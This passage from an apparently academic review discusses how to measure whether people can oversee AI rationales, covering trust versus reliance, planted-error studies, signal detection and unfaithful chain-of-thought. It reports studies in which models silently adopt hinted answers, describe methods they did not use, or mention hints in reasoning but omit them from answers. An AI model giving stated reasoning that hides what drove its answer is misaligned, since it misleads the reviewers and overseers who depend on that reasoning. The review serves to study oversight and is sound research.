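By this standard, many studies of faulty rationales measured confidence rather than trust. For example, a crowdworker who reads an AI's explanation of why it is wrong to keep a bus seat loses nothing if the AI is mistaken. Palod and colleagues paid participants 25 cents for each correct judgment, which gave them a small stake in being right.

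This objection does not affect hit rates, since a reviewer who overlooks a false tag has missed it whatever the stakes. Reviewers in some jobs are also not very vulnerable to the model's errors. When a moderator wrongly removes a post, the person who wrote it bears most of the harm. Jacovi and colleagues note that an expert can inspect a model's reasoning without taking any risk, as a teacher does when marking students' work. A moderator who checks tags is in much the same position, so an employer may learn more from the moderator's hit and false-alarm rates than from how much the moderator trusts the model.

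Even with real stakes, behaviour would not measure trust directly. Vereschak and colleagues give the example of a patient who trusts a doctor's advice but can't afford the treatment, and another who follows the advice only because there is no alternative. Similarly, a moderator may keep a tag they doubt because a manager discourages changes.

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude more directly, but in more than half of the papers that used multi-question trust questionnaires, researchers had modified the questionnaire, often without saying how. In a dissertation on trust in AI, Scharowski also stresses the difference between trust and reliance to help explain why studies differ on whether explanations increase trust. In the hotel review experiment, for example, researchers would have missed the possible effect of highlighted words on reliance if they had measured only trust.

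### True reasons that did not drive the answer

A planted error conflicts with something the reviewer can see or work out, but an unfaithful rationale may not. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model partly used a memorised shortcut for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, it instead described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. A reader could check every step of that explanation and find nothing wrong, because the school method also gives the correct total of 95.

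Reviewers can't tell whether a rationale is faithful just by reading it carefully. Suppose two filters put identical tags on the same post, but only one used the tagged words to reach its verdict. A reviewer sees the same screen in both cases and has no basis for calling one rationale unfaithful more often than the other. In signal detection terms, the hit rate for unfaithful rationales equals the false-alarm rate, so d′ is zero. After many posts, the reviewer might notice that one filter also flags posts about tapeworms, but that clue comes from the pattern of verdicts, not from reading a rationale.

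Barez and colleagues set four conditions for faithful reasoning. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must include every important cause, and they must be logically sound. Planted errors mainly test whether reviewers notice unsound reasoning. Even a planted omission differs from a failure to include an important cause, because it removes a step that the argument needs. An argument can have every step it needs and still leave out what caused the model's answer.

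The table shows three kinds of unfaithful reasoning that they discuss and how researchers can detect each.

| Kind | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent correction | The model calculates a side of a triangle as 16 but later uses the correct length, 13 | Read the steps |
| Rationalisation | The model adopts an answer suggested in the question and gives other reasons for it | Remove the suggestion and compare the answers |
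| Hidden shortcut | The model uses a memorised shortcut but describes the school method | Examine the model's internal computation |

Only the silent correction resembles a planted contradiction.

Researchers measure rationalisation by asking a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned such hints only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the method to test 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. In some hints, a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and in others the answer supposedly came from a stolen answer key.

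In Young's study, written hints changed models' answers to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, far above the 39 percent reported earlier, possibly because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

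These figures depend heavily on the scoring method. The 69.7 percent came from a language model that judged whether the reasoning had depended on the hint. A different procedure, which first searched for telltale words, gave 82.6 percent. For the professor hints, the two methods gave 53.9 and 97.3 percent, respectively. Researchers who plant an error know the right answer in advance, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that faithfulness has no gold standard that anyone can observe directly.

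Reviewers may also see less than the full reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned hints in 93 percent of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but short answers leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Whatever the cause, people who read only the answer usually wouldn't learn about the hint.

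All of these hints pointed to wrong answers, so an expert could have found a flaw in many of the arguments without discovering the hint. Helpful hints are a better example of what reviewers cannot see, because if a hint leads to a correct answer with a sound argument, the reviewer has no reason to suspect anything. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

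But failing to mention a hint does not make the whole explanation false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, because the hint may have changed the steps, which may then have produced the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

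### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of a model's reasoning influenced what it wrote later. They deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning and had the model write a later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They then gave 80 people four candidate sentences and asked them to pick the only one that had this effect.

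In one problem, about a runner who did several 60-metre sprints, the model's reasoning included the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier instruction in the reasoning to "break this down step by step" influenced that sentence. An earlier sentence that restated the problem, including the 60 metres, did not, probably because the problem itself was still in the model's input.

Participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, even though the best performers earned a bonus. They spent an average of 52 seconds per question, and those who took longer on a question did no better, so haste does not explain the wrong choices. Participants who expected to do well were no more accurate than the others.

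The test used easy arithmetic and only two models, and participants did better with DeepSeek-R1 (38 percent) than with Qwen3 (21 percent). It also measured influence on a later sentence of the reasoning, not on the final answer. Deleting a remark about working step by step may change what the model writes later without changing its solution. Still, the results suggest that people cannot reliably tell how a model used its reasoning by reading it.

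### Testing faithfulness by changing the input

Whether an explanation is faithful may not matter much for a single decision. Fok and Weld argue that an unfaithful explanation is good enough if it lets the reader verify the answer. A moderator can use accurate tags to confirm that a post breaks the rules, whatever led the filter to flag it. Faithfulness matters more for predicting what the filter will do next, such as whether it will also remove advice about tapeworms.

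To find out, someone has to change the input or the model. A moderator could replace "immigrants" with "plumbers" in the flagged post and run the filter again. Professions are not a protected group, so if the filter still labels the post hate speech, that label did not require the post to mention a protected group.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same point about medical AI. A model's answer can be complete and correct even if its stated reasoning did not cause it, so measuring faithfulness requires an intervention, such as deleting a reasoning step. But if the answer doesn't change, the result can be hard to interpret, because the step may have been unnecessary or the remaining steps may contain the same information.

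Researchers could combine this approach with planted errors by building a simple filter whose rule they know, as Baer and colleagues did with their time-series classifier. They could then show reviewers tags that are true of a post but played no part in the filter's verdict, and let half the reviewers edit the posts and rerun the filter. Only that half would have a fair chance of finding the unfaithful tags.

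### What each result supports

The table lists results that a study with planted errors might produce, and what researchers would need to add to interpret them.

| Result | What it supports | What it does not show | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss many planted errors | Similar errors could get past them under similar conditions | That they trusted the rationales | An expert baseline to show which errors people can find, and an incentive to show how many misses come from low effort |
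| Reviewers flag most faulty rationales | They suspect that something is wrong | That they found the planted error | A locating task, with clean items to count false alarms |
| Decisions are equally accurate with correct and faulty rationales | The errors changed few decisions | Whether reviewers noticed the errors or ignored the rationales | A no-rationale control to show whether they used the rationales, and a locating task to show what they noticed |
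| Decisions are less accurate with faulty rationales than with correct ones | Some reviewers used the rationales | Whether the correct ones helped or the faulty ones did harm | A no-rationale control |
| Trust falls when researchers plant errors | Some of the trust depended on the rationale | Whether reviewers reacted to a false claim or to clumsy wording | Correct rationales with equally clumsy wording |
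| Trust ratings stay the same after reviewers notice errors | Their stated attitude did not change | That they will accept later errors | A record of what they accept afterwards, with an incentive to be right |
| Reviewers catch nearly all planted errors | They can check claims against what they see | That they would recognise an unfaithful rationale | A model with a known rule, and tools for changing its input |
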